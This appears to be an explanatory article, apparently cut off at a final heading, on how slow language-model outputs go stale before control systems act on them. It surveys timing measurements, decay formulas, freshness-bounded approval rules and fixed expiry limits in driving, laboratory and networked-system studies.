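# Stale decisions: when a language model's output is used after the situation has changed

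## What is a stale decision, and how does a slow language model produce one?

A stale decision is one that fitted the situation it was based on but no longer fits the situation in which a system applies it. Any machine that acts on a stored judgement can have this fault. It has become a practical problem for large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because engineers now connect them to simulated cars, laboratory instruments and web services. An LLM produces its answer one piece, or token, at a time, and an answer that involves some reasoning can take several seconds, while the traffic or the experiment carries on. The rest of the system often then stores the answer and acts on it until the next one arrives.

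Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, give an everyday example. At 13:05 a user asks an assistant to find somewhere for a walk-in dinner at 20:30, and the assistant picks the best-rated restaurant within walking distance. At 18:40 the grid operator announces emergency works that will cut power to the restaurant's district from 19:50. The choice was right when the assistant made it, but the outage makes it wrong by dinner time. A more capable model with the same facts would have picked the same restaurant.

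### Stale, mistaken and out of date

An observer can easily confuse a stale decision with a plain mistake. If a model recommends overtaking because it misjudged a distance, the recommendation was wrong from the start, and delivering it sooner would not have helped. *ASSCG* (Ang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a mistake in a driving simulator. ASSCG is a small program that decides at each frame whether a car's planner should consult an LLM. On one straight stretch of road, a planner that consulted the LLM at every frame had a collision, while the same planner under ASSCG's control avoided it with three consultations in about 150 frames. The LLM's guidance made the driving worse in frames 25 to 40, but the guidance was new at every frame, so its age cannot explain the harm.

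Relying on old training knowledge is a different problem from making a stale decision. A language model learns from text that ends at some date, so it may recommend a restaurant that has since closed. A web search before answering fixes that, but a search at 13:05 could not have found a notice that the grid operator published at 18:40. Merimi and colleagues built a set of 75 fictional decisions, 48 of which later news overturned. They gave three models perfect evidence at the time of deciding and nothing afterwards. All three scored 36%, the share of decisions (27 of 75) that the news did not overturn. The test's design forces that result, since every model starts from the same correct choice, so it illustrates the definition more than it measures the models.

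Counting stale decisions requires separating them from decisions that were wrong when they were made. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied LLMs that approve or reject an action before a system carries it out. They count an approval as expired only if a reference checker accepts the action at the time of the check and rejects it at the time of use. They also report the share of a model's approvals that are invalid at the time of use, but note that this looser measure mixes the model's errors with the effects of time.

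A decision can also be stale because it is too cautious, such as an instruction to stop for an obstacle that has since gone. *Risk-Adaptive Edge-Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 failures of its own system in simulated roadworks. In nine of them, the car made all or most of its evasive manoeuvre but did not get past the closure within 30 s, commonly because the onboard software was still using its earlier, cautious reading of the scene.

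### From observation to use

A decision gets older at each step between observation and use. A sensor or a program observes the situation, software turns the observation into a request, the model computes an answer (a step called inference), a network delivers it, and a program stores it and finally uses it.

People tend to forget the request step, in which software has to assemble the prompt and may also have to compress and upload camera images or wait its turn. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) timed this step in a simulated automated laboratory, where a model decides whether to accept or reject a sample. Preparation and the deliberate spacing of calls took a median of 4.6 s before the model received anything, more than twice the median of 2.06 s that the main model, Claude Haiku 5.5, took to reason and answer. The 4.6 s figure depends heavily on how the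 experimenters spaced their calls, so another laboratory would get a different one.

Inference usually takes the longest, and its duration varies widely. Without reasoning, Haiku answered in a median of 0.88 s. Larger models took longer on harder cases. Between easy and hard decisions, the median rose from 2.8 to 7.8 s for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 1.3 to 10.2 s for Claude Fable 5.1. Hard decisions, where a strong model is most needed, are therefore also the oldest when they arrive. In *Steins; Gate Drive*, Qiu and Schotten (2026) put five models in charge of a simulated car that needs a decision every second. Mean response times ranged from 0.28 s to 20.31 s. The fastest model to respond, a small one, drove at an average of only 9.5 km/h, so a fast response alone does not ensure good driving.

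A model also answers more slowly when it is handling other requests at the same time. Barazandeh and colleagues ran an open model, Qwen3-8B, on a single graphics processor and sent it requests in bursts. With 8 requests at once, an answer with reasoning took 39.4 s on average, including 37.3 s to generate the text. With 56 at once, it took 87.4 s. The answers were only slightly longer (1,430 tokens against 1,359), but the processor generated each one at about half the speed, and the wait for the first token grew from 2.0 to 9.3 s.

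Network delivery adds further delay, and the answer is then stored. Its age can grow unnoticed during storage because the stored answer doesn't change. Suppose a model needs *L* seconds for each answer and receives a new observation every *P* seconds. Each answer takes effect when the observation behind it is *L* seconds old and stays in effect until the next answer arrives, when that observation is *L* + *P* seconds old. If a model takes 2 s per answer and starts on a new observation as soon as it finishes, the system therefore always acts on information that is between 2 and 4 s old.

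Most tests of LLM agents don't reveal stale decisions, because the simulated world pauses while the model computes. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that measure time in tokens and advance at a fixed rate whether or not the agent has an answer ready. An agent that reasoned at length before acting scored 0.92 out of 1 when the game allowed 32,000 tokens per step, and 0.05 when it allowed 4,000. In one round of Snake, the agent planned from a position the snake had already left, and following the plan drove the snake into a wall. Stale plans explain only part of the drop, because the game also substitutes a default move whenever the agent has no answer ready.

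### Why the clock starts at the observation

The decision age is the time from the observation on which a decision rests to when a system applies the decision. It starts at the observation because the answer contains no information about later events, so an answer that arrives 2 s after the observation is already 2 s old. Counting from the answer's arrival may be more convenient, since the receiving program can record that time by itself, but it would leave out those 2 s.

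Engineers in neighbouring fields also measure the age of information from its origin rather than its receipt. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), Kaul, Yates and Gruteser introduced a measure of information age in 2012 for networks that carry status updates. The survey *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) writes it as Δ(*t*) = *t* − *u*(*t*), where *u*(*t*) is the time when the newest update received by time *t* originated. For computers that must meet deadlines, *Optimizing Logical Execution Time Model for Both Determinism and Low Latency* (2023) uses "data age" for the longest time that a sensor event influences the system, including storage at the end of the chain. Shraga and colleagues likewise count an approval's age from the observation. They convert this age into control steps, which are cycles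 of the program that operates the machine, by dividing the elapsed time by the length of a step and rounding up. A delay of 2 s is 8 steps of 0.25 s, or 20 steps of 0.1 s.

Merimi and colleagues split the age in two:

age at action = (time of decision − time of last verification) + (time of action − time of decision)

Looking things up just before deciding shortens the first gap. The task sets the second gap, so fresher evidence cannot shorten it. In the dinner example, the dinner would have been more than seven hours away however recent the evidence was.

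The share of decisions that arrive in time can change greatly depending on when timing starts. When Barazandeh and colleagues allowed 2.1 s from sending the request, 98.8% of Haiku's direct answers and 54.5% of its reasoned ones arrived in time. On another 600 decisions, they allowed 2.1 s from when the measurement became available, and at least 96.5% of both kinds had missed the deadline before the model's response time was even counted. The driving system of Ma and colleagues accepts advice on anything but a lane change for up to 2 s after the remote model generated it, but a request may run for up to 5 s before the car gives up on it. In the worst case, advice can influence the car's speed almost 7 s after the cameras took the pictures.

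Whether an old decision still fits the situation depends on what has changed since the observation, not on age alone. In the laboratory experiment, the sample did not change while the model reasoned, so late answers still fitted, although the system discarded them. At the 2.1 s deadline, the late answers were worth about five times as much as those that arrived on time.

### The slow model and the fast controller

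A car or a robot cannot wait several seconds for each command, so designers pair the language model with a faster controller. The model produces a recommendation, called an advisory, at intervals ranging from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. The controller carries out the advisory, acting at every control step.

Advisories tend to be coarse. *Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning* (2026) limits the LLM to short sequences of directives such as left, right or keep, plus a driving style that sets a reference speed. Other components work out the path, on the grounds that an LLM is neither precise nor fast enough to produce a trajectory. In Ma and colleagues' system, the remote model returns a manoeuvre, an optional target speed, a confidence score and a proposed period of validity, and onboard software decides whether to follow the advisory.

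*Asynchronous Large Language Model Enhanced Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents AsyncDriver, an early form of this design in driving. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model receives a description of the scene and routing instructions, such as to turn right in 120 m. It outputs a list of numbers that summarises the guidance. A fast planner calculates the car's path ten times a second, using this list as one of its inputs. Between calls to the LLM, the planner reuses the last list.

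A planner stores the LLM's guidance because calling the LLM at every step takes too much time and computing power, and going without guidance between calls would lose most of its benefit. Chen and colleagues found that calling the LLM at every third step cut the computing time by nearly 40% and the score by about 1%. Even with 149 steps between calls, which meant a single call per scenario, AsyncDriver scored more than a point higher than GameFormer, a planner without an LLM that scored 62.05 out of 100 on the same difficult scenarios.

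The old advice seems to have worked largely because the system stored a route, which changes slowly, and the fast planner still saw the current traffic at every step. Ang and colleagues, who built ASSCG on top of AsyncDriver, warn that stale guidance can accumulate when the planner keeps using it well beyond the period in which a new call would have returned much the same thing.

Decisions can also be stored for much shorter periods. LMDrive, an open-source driving agent, needs 89 ms for each call to its model in a simulator that advances every 50 ms. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* that it calls the model on every second step and repeats the previous command in between. Their replacement refreshes the large model's view of the scene every 0.2 s, while a small network computes a new path at every step.

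### A worked example

Two cars travel in the same lane at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 40 m apart. The rear car sends its observation to a slow model, which advises keeping the current speed. The advice is sound at the time of the observation, because the gap is steady. Half a second later, the front car starts braking at 4 m/s².

After *s* seconds of braking, the gap has shrunk by ½ × 4 × *s*² metres, and the cars are closing at 4*s* m/s. The time to collision is the remaining gap divided by the closing speed. The last column of the table shows the room to stop, which is the distance from the rear car to the point where the front car will come to rest.

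| Time since observation | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Room to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40.0 m | 0 m/s | none | 130.6 m |
| 2 s | 35.5 m | 6 m/s | 5.9 s | 80.6 m |
| 3 s | 27.5 m | 10 m/s | 2.8 s | 55.6 m |
| 4 s | 15.5 m | 14 m/s | 1.1 s | 30.6 m |

Suppose the advisory arrives after 2 s. It already fits the situation less well, but the rear car has plenty of time to correct it. If the model needs another 2 s for its next answer and the controller holds the old one, the rear car is still doing 25 m/s at 4 s. Hard braking at 8 m/s² from that speed takes 25² ÷ (2 × 8) = 39.1 m, and only 30.6 m remain. Even if the brakes act at once, the rear car hits the car ahead about 1.4 s later, at a relative speed of roughly 8.5 m/s.

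Hard braking would still have prevented the crash up to about 3.7 s after the observation. A rule that discards advisories 2 s after they arrive would have kept this one in use until 4 s after the observation, too late to prevent the crash. If the rule had counted the 2 s from the observation instead, it would have discarded the advisory on arrival, when 80.6 m remained.

Engineers can guard against such an outcome in five ways. The simplest is to set a maximum age, often called time-to-live (TTL), beyond which the controller may not use the advisory. The controller can also check, just before acting, that a stated condition still holds, for instance that the time to collision exceeds 3 s. If the advisory includes a number, such as a target speed or a braking force, the controller can recompute it from the current gap. If the scene changes suddenly, the system can ask the model again before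 the next scheduled call. When no valid advisory is available, the controller needs a fallback, such as a simple rule that keeps a safe distance.

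## How long does a decision stay right, and can that be estimated?

The simplest estimate assumes that a fact is equally likely to change in any second, however long it has already held. If the fact changes at a constant rate λ, the probability that it still holds after a time *t* is

P(still holds) = e^(−λ*t*)

Suppose a car's advisory depends on the left lane being free, and the lane's status changes at a rate of 0.1 per second, or once every 10 s on average. The probability that the lane has stayed free is e^(−0.2), about 82%, after 2 s and e^(−0.5), about 61%, after 5 s. It falls to half after 6.9 s.

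### The limit on what fresh evidence can do

Merimi and colleagues use this formula to show how little fresh evidence can guarantee. Since the evidence ages both before the decision and between deciding and acting, the probability splits into two factors:

P(holds at action) = e^(−λ × gap before deciding) × e^(−λ × gap between deciding and acting)

The first factor is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the system verifies the fact at the moment it decides. The probability therefore cannot exceed the second factor, which Merimi and colleagues call the freshness ceiling. In the lane example, evidence that is 3 s old at the decision and 5 s old at the action is still right 61% of the time. Checking the lane again just before deciding raises that to 82%, the ceiling for a 2 s gap between decision and action. To reach 90% by timing alone, the system would have to act within about 1.05 s of deciding.

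The time a slow model spends computing is part of the gap, and fresh evidence can't shorten it because the model works from the observation in its request. Only information that arrives later, such as a sensor reading taken just before the car changes lane, can improve on the ceiling.

The ceiling drops further when a decision depends on several facts. If the facts change independently, their rates add up. Suppose overtaking is right only while the left lane is free, the car in front holds its speed and the road beyond is clear, and each of these conditions fails at a rate of 0.1 per second. The combined rate is 0.3 per second, so the advice has a 55% chance of still being right after 2 s and a 22% chance after 5 s. These chances would be higher if the facts tended to change together. The dinner in the previous section also depended, less visibly, on the substation that supplied the restaurant's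 district.

The formula also shows how much less likely an answer is to still be right if it is held until the next one arrives. If λ = 0.1 per second, then for the model in the previous section whose answers are always 2 to 4 s old, the probability that a single fact still holds falls from 82% to 67% during each cycle and averages 74%.

### Measuring the rate, and where a single rate fails

Using the formula requires a value for λ, which is best estimated in a setting where someone has recorded the changes. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) did this for stored answers to web questions in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*. They collected about 8,000 questions, saved the web pages behind them, and fetched the pages again after 1 hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and 7 days. From the changes, they fitted a half-life for each kind of question, which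 is the time in which half of the content changes. It was 22 days for historical facts and definitions, 16 days for company and policy facts, 15 hours for financial and other news, and 3 hours for live scores and prices. They assumed a half-life of 30 seconds for traffic and weather because they could not measure it.

The FreshCache system uses these half-lives to allow reuse of an answer only while the estimated risk of staleness is below 10%. It assumes that finished answers go stale at 1.5 times the rate of the pages. Under that rule, a news answer with a 15-hour half-life stays usable for about an hour and a half, and a sports score for about 18 minutes. The usable life is only about a tenth of the half-life because reuse stops at a 10% risk, well before the 50% point that defines a half-life.

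But these half-lives measure changes to pages, and a page can change without affecting the answer. That is presumably why "timeless" facts have a half-life of only 22 days. Mansoor and colleagues had a small language model examine 396 of the changes that appeared within 24 hours, and it judged that only 34.3% would make the stored answer wrong.

A single rate of change can also mislead. Mansoor and colleagues found 477 changed pages after 1 hour, 699 after 24 hours and 1,195 after 7 days. If every page had the same constant rate, the count would have risen far more steeply during the first day. Some pages probably change almost continuously while others hardly change at all, so a rate taken from the first hour is a poor guide to the rest of the week. Using separate rates for each kind of question only partly helps. When the researchers fitted the half-lives to the 1-hour data and tested them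 on the 24-hour data, 3.3% of reused answers rested on a page that had changed. Fitting and testing on the same data gave a misleadingly low 1.4%. A small neural network with 25 inputs, including each website's past volatility, reduced the figure to 0.1%. On two other collections of questions, however, using the network meant that far fewer answers could be reused, and the researchers recommend the simple half-lives for unfamiliar material.

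A constant rate is a poor assumption in several other cases:

- Changes come in bursts, as Merimi and colleagues acknowledge. After an accident, lanes, speeds and routes all change within seconds, and then little may change for an hour. The ledger experiments in which they tested other parts of their theory did not test the constant rate.
- Some changes follow a timetable. A traffic light that stays green for 30 s is quite safe to rely on after 5 s and very unsafe after 28 s.
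- A quantity can move steadily towards a limit. A car 100 m from an obstacle is in no danger of hitting it in the next tenth of a second, but the danger grows as the gap closes.
- A fact can change back. The formula gives the chance that a fact has held without interruption, which is lower than the chance that it holds when the system acts.

Engineers sometimes use the same curve without measuring any rate. Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, describe a pavement delivery robot whose fast planner proposes paths and whose slower vision-language model picks one of them. The robot gives the model's choice a weight of e^(−age/τ), with τ typically set between 3 and 5 s. With τ = 4 s, a choice made 2 s ago keeps 61% of its original weight, and one made 8 s ago keeps 14%. If 1/τ is treated as the rate of change λ, these settings give values between 0.2 and 0.33 per second.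 Their simulation cannot confirm such values because nothing in the scene changes in a way that would make an old choice wrong.

### How much of the time is the decision in use out of date?

The ceiling concerns one decision at one moment. When a system holds each answer until the next one arrives, it also matters how much of its running time it spends on stale answers. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) measured this in eight simulated streams of events. In one of them, a program decides when to pause a call recorder while a customer reads out card details. A model receives the current situation at every time step, and the program applies the model's latest answer. Because the rules are explicit, a reference program can work out the right decision at every instant.

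This lets Lin and Wang separate staleness from plain error exactly. They count a moment as stale if the decision in use is wrong, the model's answer was right for what it observed, and the right decision has changed since that observation.

GPT-6 Astra, at its lowest reasoning setting, answered correctly for 99.9% of the situations it was given. But its median response time was 2.35 s, and the decision in use was stale 47.4% of the time, averaged over streams with new evidence every 0.5 to 8 s. Jev, a commercial model built for quick decisions, answered in 0.23 s, and its decisions were stale only 3.7% of the time. However, the decision in use had been wrong from the start 35.1% of the time.

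When every answer takes the same time *L* and arrives before the right decision changes again, the loss follows from simple counting. Each change costs *L* seconds, during which the old decision stays in force. If a run of length *T* contains *K* periods with different right decisions, a model that never makes a mistake is right for this share of the time:

share of time right = 1 − *KL* / *T*

*K* includes the opening period, when the program is still waiting for its first answer, and averages about 23 across the streams. When evidence arrives every 8 s, a run lasts 480 s, so a delay of 2.35 s in each period adds up to about 54 s and leaves the model right for about 89% of the time. Astra's measured share was 87.5%. When evidence arrives every 2 s, the run lasts 120 s and the same 54 s would be 45% of it, although the formula is less reliable there because the right decision can change again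 before an answer arrives.

Multiplying the number of changes per second by the delay gives λ*t*, the product in e^(−λ*t*). When λ*t* is small, both calculations give nearly the same loss. Neither accounts for differences between one moment and another, so a system can't use them to distinguish a decision that will last a minute from one that is about to fail.

### Replaying approvals against a later state

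Shraga and colleagues looked for a way to estimate how long a decision stays right in self-adaptive systems, programs that adjust their own settings while they run. A controller proposes each adjustment, and an LLM approves or rejects it. If the state changes before an approval is used, security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. They usually worry about an attacker making the change, but here the system's ordinary operation can cause it.

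To measure the fault, Shraga and colleagues replay recorded runs of five simulators:

- DeltaIoT simulates a wireless sensor network that adjusts its communication settings under interference. The condition for approving an action is that the network loses at most 10% of its packets.
- SimTune tunes a simulator used to manage computing work in data centres and at the edge of a network.
- mRUBiS is an online marketplace that repairs its own components. A utility score must stay at or above 27.
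- SWITCH changes between object-detection models as the load on the system varies, and must also keep a utility score above a threshold.
- SimDex distributes jobs among servers and must keep the average delay at or below 5.

A fixed program, the reference checker, tests whether an action the controller proposed during a recorded run was acceptable in the state at that step. It then tests the same action against the state recorded *K* steps later in the same run. If the two results differ, *K* steps were enough to change the answer. Shraga and colleagues tried *K* values of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10 and used 8 for their main comparison. The length of a step differs between simulators, so eight steps don't represent the same time in each.

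### Three rates that are easy to confuse

The study reports three percentages that look alike but have different denominators.

| Rate | Out of | What it counts | Result at eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed verdicts | all proposed actions | verdicts that changed in either direction | 5.3–48.4% across five simulators |
| Expired approvals | approved actions that were acceptable when checked | actions no longer acceptable when used | 3.4–24.7% across five simulators |
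| Invalid approvals | all actions that an LLM approved | actions unacceptable when used, for whatever reason | 11.5–36.8% across four LLMs, in DeltaIoT |

An invented example shows how three rates can differ on the same run. A controller proposes 100 actions, of which 60 are acceptable when checked. Eight steps later, 15 of the 60 have become unacceptable, and 20 of the other 40 have become acceptable. The rate of changed verdicts is 35 out of 100, or 35%. The rate of expired approvals is 15 out of 60, or 25%. Suppose an LLM approves all 60 acceptable actions and, by mistake, 10 of the others, 6 of which are still unacceptable at the time of use. Its rate of invalid approvals is 21 out of 70, or 30%, although only 15 of the 21 became unacceptable after the check.

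The 48.4% figure, which comes from DeltaIoT, includes missed opportunities, meaning actions that the checker would have rejected at first and accepted later. It therefore does not mean that nearly half of all approvals became unsafe. The rate of expired approvals in DeltaIoT was 24.0%.

Verdicts also did not change at the constant rate the formula assumes. In DeltaIoT and SimTune, about 48% of verdicts had changed after one step, and that share hardly moved afterward. If 48% of the remaining verdicts changed permanently at each step, more than 99% would have changed after eight. Readings that jump back and forth across their threshold would produce the observed pattern, but the curves are not enough to confirm this cause. In mRUBiS, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, while a constant rate of permanent change would have given about 76%. The share stayed roughly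 flat in SWITCH and was only 5.3% after eight steps in SimDex. An approval's age therefore helps estimate whether it still holds in mRUBiS, but is nearly useless for this in DeltaIoT after the first step.

Shraga and colleagues measured the rate of invalid approvals in a separate audit of four models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini. They gave each model the state, the proposed action and the condition to check. In DeltaIoT, between 11.5% and 36.8% of a model's approvals were invalid eight steps later. It is unclear how much of this rate is due to staleness, because the two open models are very small and may well have approved actions that were already unacceptable. The rates can't be used to rank the models either, because each approved a different set of actions. A stronger model would presumably make fewer of these errors, but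 GPT-6 Astra's results in Lin and Wang's streams suggest that staleness would remain even if a model made almost none.

### Estimating a lifetime from distance and movement

Shraga and colleagues derive their estimate of how long a decision stays right from a reading's distance to its safety threshold and how fast the reading is changing. A reading takes longer to cross the threshold when it is farther away or changing more slowly.

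Let *m* be the distance between the current reading and the threshold, measured on the safe side. Suppose the reading can never move by more than *b* in one step. After *K* steps it has moved by at most *K* × *b*. If *K* × *b* is no larger than *m*, the reading cannot have crossed the threshold, so the approval is safe for any number of steps up to

lifetime = *m* / *b*

This would be a guarantee if *b*, the largest possible movement, were known, but in most systems it isn't. Shraga and colleagues replace *b* with an average of recent movement. At every step, the new average is 10% of the size of the latest change in the reading plus 90% of the previous average. They also set a minimum for the average, so that a reading that stops changing doesn't get an endless lifetime, and a maximum for the lifetime itself.

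In DeltaIoT, the packet-loss threshold is 0.10. If packet loss is currently 0.06 and has recently been moving by 0.004 per step, the decision's estimated lifetime is (0.10 − 0.06) / 0.004 = 10 steps. If it has been moving by 0.008 per step, the estimate is 5 steps. An approval that takes eight steps to arrive would still be usable in the first case but would have expired in the second, even though packet loss was the same in both when the LLM checked the action.

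The resulting rule, which Shraga and colleagues call the Freshness-Bounded Shield, lets an action through only if the LLM approved it, the reading was on the safe side of the threshold at the check, and the approval's age does not exceed its estimated lifetime. Otherwise, the system uses a fallback. The rule takes only a few arithmetic operations per step and needs neither a second LLM call nor a model of the system's behavior.

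Dividing distance by movement assumes that the reading moves steadily towards the threshold, but many quantities move back and forth. A reading that takes random steps of 0.004, equally likely to go up or down, has typically moved only about 0.013 after 10 steps, because many of the steps cancel out. The chance that it has covered the full 0.04 is well below 1%. For such a reading, the estimate is very cautious, and the system will discard many approvals that were still good.

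In *When to Ask for Help*, Zhang (2026) found evidence of this kind of wandering in FiS-VLA, a robot model in which a slow module passes an internal summary of the scene to a fast module that produces the movements. The difference between an old summary and a fresh one grew with the square root of the old summary's age, as it does in a random walk. Yet fresh summaries gave no better movements than summaries up to eight fast steps old. This shows that a decision can stay good after the information behind it has measurably changed. However, the test fed the model recorded states, so its own errors could not build up, and the result may not carry over to a robot whose movements affect the states it meets next.

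### Did the estimate reduce expired approvals?

Shraga and colleagues tested the rule on approvals from the reference checker. These are by definition right when made, so any later failure is due to the passage of time. They ran each version with 30 matched random seeds per simulator (60 for SimDex) and also tested simpler rules based only on the distance or only on recent movement. For each rule, the table gives the percentage of the approvals it let through that had expired after eight steps.

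| Simulator | No freshness check | Distance only | Movement only | Distance and movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT | 24.0 | 0.0 | 23.9 | 0.0 |
| SimTune | 24.7 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| mRUBiS | 13.8 | 0.0 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| SWITCH | 6.8 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| SimDex | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The full rule cut expired approvals from 3.4–24.7% to 0–1.8%. Most of the benefit evidently comes from the distance to the threshold. Using movement alone made almost no difference in three simulators, and using distance alone did better than the full rule in two.

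A rule can reach zero percent by refusing nearly everything, so a low percentage does not show that a rule is best. The study also compares the average reward the DeltaIoT system earned per run, where closer to zero is better.

| Rule in DeltaIoT, at eight steps | Average reward |
|---|---|
| No freshness check | −960 |
| Distance and movement | −960 |
| Movement only | −965 |
| Distance only | −1050 |
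| Fixed deadline | −1200 |

Using distance alone removed all expired approvals but lost 90 points, which suggests that it also refused many good ones. The full rule removed them without losing any points, which is the best argument for including movement in the estimate. This result comes from one simulator at one delay.

The comparison with the fixed deadline shows less than the gap between −960 and −1200 suggests. Every approval in the test was eight steps old, so a deadline based only on age had to accept all of them or refuse all of them. The −1200 appears to be the result of refusing them all and relying on the fallback throughout. In a real system, ages vary from call to call, and a deadline would accept the quicker answers. Separate evidence is needed to judge how well fixed limits work under those conditions, for instance in driving.

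The unchanged reward is also odd. Without a freshness check, 24% of the approvals had expired by the time they were used, yet removing them left the average reward at −960. Either the expired approvals barely lowered the reward, or the fallback lowered it about as much as the rule raised it. The lower expiry rate covers only the approvals the rule let through, so it does not show that the network lost fewer packets or worked better overall.

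### What can defeat the estimate

An average of past movement can't be used to predict a sudden change. In the earlier example of the calmer network, the reading is 0.06, recent movement is 0.004 and the estimated lifetime is 10 steps. If new interference now adds 0.02 to the packet loss at every step, the reading reaches the threshold after two steps and crosses it on the third, seven steps before the estimated lifetime ends. The estimate for the next approval, made after one step of interference, is also too long. The reading is then 0.08, but the average has risen only to 0.0056 because the latest change counts for a tenth, so the estimated lifetime is three full steps when the true one is a single step. The average needs between six and seven steps to cover half the distance to a new level of movement.

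A stale approval is also likely to do the most harm when the situation changes suddenly. In the previous section's two-car example, the gap was steady until the front car braked. An estimate based on recent movement would have assigned the longest lifetime the cap allowed to the advice to keep the current speed, moments before that advice became dangerous. Giving the latest movement more weight would make the estimate react faster, but only after the change had begun, and it would shorten lifetimes whenever a sensor was noisy. Shraga and colleagues used one weight for all five simulators and did not measure how much the results depend on it.

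The replay method does not recreate the effects of a delay. The state recorded eight steps later comes from a run in which the controller kept acting. In a real system that waited eight steps for approval, the action would not yet have taken effect, and the state might be worse or better than the recorded one. Suppose the action was to raise the transmission power because packet loss was climbing. If the controller raised the power at once, the recording shows a healthy network eight steps later, but a network still waiting for approval would have kept losing packets. Replay therefore measures how often conditions change over that period when the controller acts without waiting.

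No one has yet run the rule on approvals from a live model. The timing test used the reference checker's approvals, and the audit of the four LLMs did not apply the rule. A live model could bring new difficulties because its response times vary, so approvals would arrive at many different ages. The rule also checks only a single reading, so it would let through an action the model had wrongly approved if that reading was well on the safe side of its threshold. Many decisions have no such reading. Packet loss can be measured against a threshold, but it is hard to say how far the choice of a restaurant is from becoming wrong.

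Shraga and colleagues present the rule as one way to meet a more general requirement, which they call a freshness contract. An approval must be right when the model gives it and still be valid when the system uses it. To make this enforceable, each approval should include the situation and action that the model checked, the time of the observation, and a rule for when the approval expires or needs another check. The designer must also specify a fallback and justify it for that system, since doing nothing or repeating the last action is not always safe. For example, a car that holds its speed when an advisory expires may still be doing what the advisory said.

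## What do fixed time limits protect against, and what do they miss?

For most driving advice, no single reading can be used to estimate how long it stays valid, so engineers usually set a fixed expiry limit instead. The program that receives an advisory stores a timestamp with it. At every control step, the fast controller subtracts the timestamp from the current time. If the result exceeds the limit, it drops the advisory and uses the fallback.

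A fixed time limit adds almost no overhead and protects against several common faults. Without one, the last advisory would stay in force indefinitely if the network failed or the model's server stalled. A limit also removes answers that waited unusually long in a queue. But it treats an advisory the same whether or not the traffic has changed.

### A car with two limits

In Ma and colleagues' simulation, a car carries a small vision-language model and an object detector, and can query a larger remote model, GPT-5 mini. Each query contains left, front and right camera images, the car's speed and acceleration, the onboard model's description of the scene, and the lane changes that the road layout currently allows.

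The car sends a request at startup and whenever its onboard software rates the danger higher on a four-level scale from no hazard to a blocked lane. While a hazard persists, it may send another request every 3 s. If nothing happens, it sends one after 10 s anyway, to limit how long a hazard missed by the onboard model goes unexamined.

The car discards advice with a confidence score below 0.60. It accepts ordinary advice, such as to slow down, for up to 2 s after the remote model generated it, and lane-change advice for up to 5 s. The remote model also proposes how long its advice should stay valid, but this can only shorten the car's limits, not extend them. This is sensible because the proposal is based on the same images as the advice and cannot reflect later events. Just before a lane change, the car also checks that the target lane runs in the same direction and is clear for 20 m ahead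 and 10 m behind.

The confidence threshold does little to protect against stale advice, because the confidence score does not fall as the advice ages. The score is also the model's own uncalibrated rating, so 0.60 does not mean a 60% chance of being right.

The time limits and the request schedule together determine how much of the time the car has valid remote advice. On a clear road, it requests advice once every 10 s, and ordinary advice lasts at most 2 s, so the car drives without valid advice at least 80% of the time. Even with a request every 3 s, it would do so at least a third of the time. The fallback is therefore how this car normally drives, and its quality matters at least as much as the choice of limit.

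### What the simulated drives can show

Ma and colleagues compared three systems in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The first used the schedule above. The second sent a request about every 3 s and had no onboard vision-language model. The third used only its onboard models. Each system drove 40 runs of 30 s, ten in each of four situations: a clear road, a car in the next lane, a stationary obstacle, and roadworks that required a lane change.

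| System | Tasks completed (of 40) | Runs with automatic emergency braking | Remote requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard only | 30 | 11 | 0 |
| Periodic requests | 40 | 11 | 399 |
| Adaptive requests | 40 | 5 | 183 |

No run ended in a collision. The onboard-only car stopped at the roadworks in all ten runs, so the remote advice was useful there. The adaptive schedule needed 54.1% fewer requests than the periodic one.

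The difference in emergency brakings is harder to interpret. The emergency system brakes fully when the gap is 5 m or less or the time to collision is 1.5 s or less, but Ma and colleagues did not count an activation if a model's decision had already made the car brake as hard. Unlike the periodic car, the adaptive car had an onboard model that could make it brake that hard, so the counts of 5 and 11 partly reflect which component braked first.

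In another test, roadworks appeared 5 s into the run, and the researchers added network delay. Each system drove 20 trials under each condition. Each cell shows the periodic system's result first, then the adaptive system's.

| Network | Tasks completed | Emergency brakings | Mean time to complete the lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 18 / 17 | 3 / 1 | 5.5 s / 7.4 s |
| 0.5 s added | 16 / 17 | 8 / 6 | 6.0 s / 8.8 s |
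| 1 s added, 10% loss | 13 / 13 | 17 / 5 | 7.5 s / 11.2 s |

Sending the model fewer requests usually made the car change lanes later. In five matched cases of the same kind without added delay, the researchers also removed the requests triggered by rising danger and kept only those at startup and after 10 s. With all the requests in place, the car changed lanes earlier in four of the five cases, with a median advantage of 1.3 s.

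These trials compare whole systems, so they cannot isolate the effect of the time limits. Both systems with remote access used the same limits, and Ma and colleagues neither varied nor removed them. On the slowest network, the periodic car needed emergency braking in 17 of 20 trials. Its advice could have arrived late, expired or been lost, and the results do not separate these causes.

### Which moment should start the clock?

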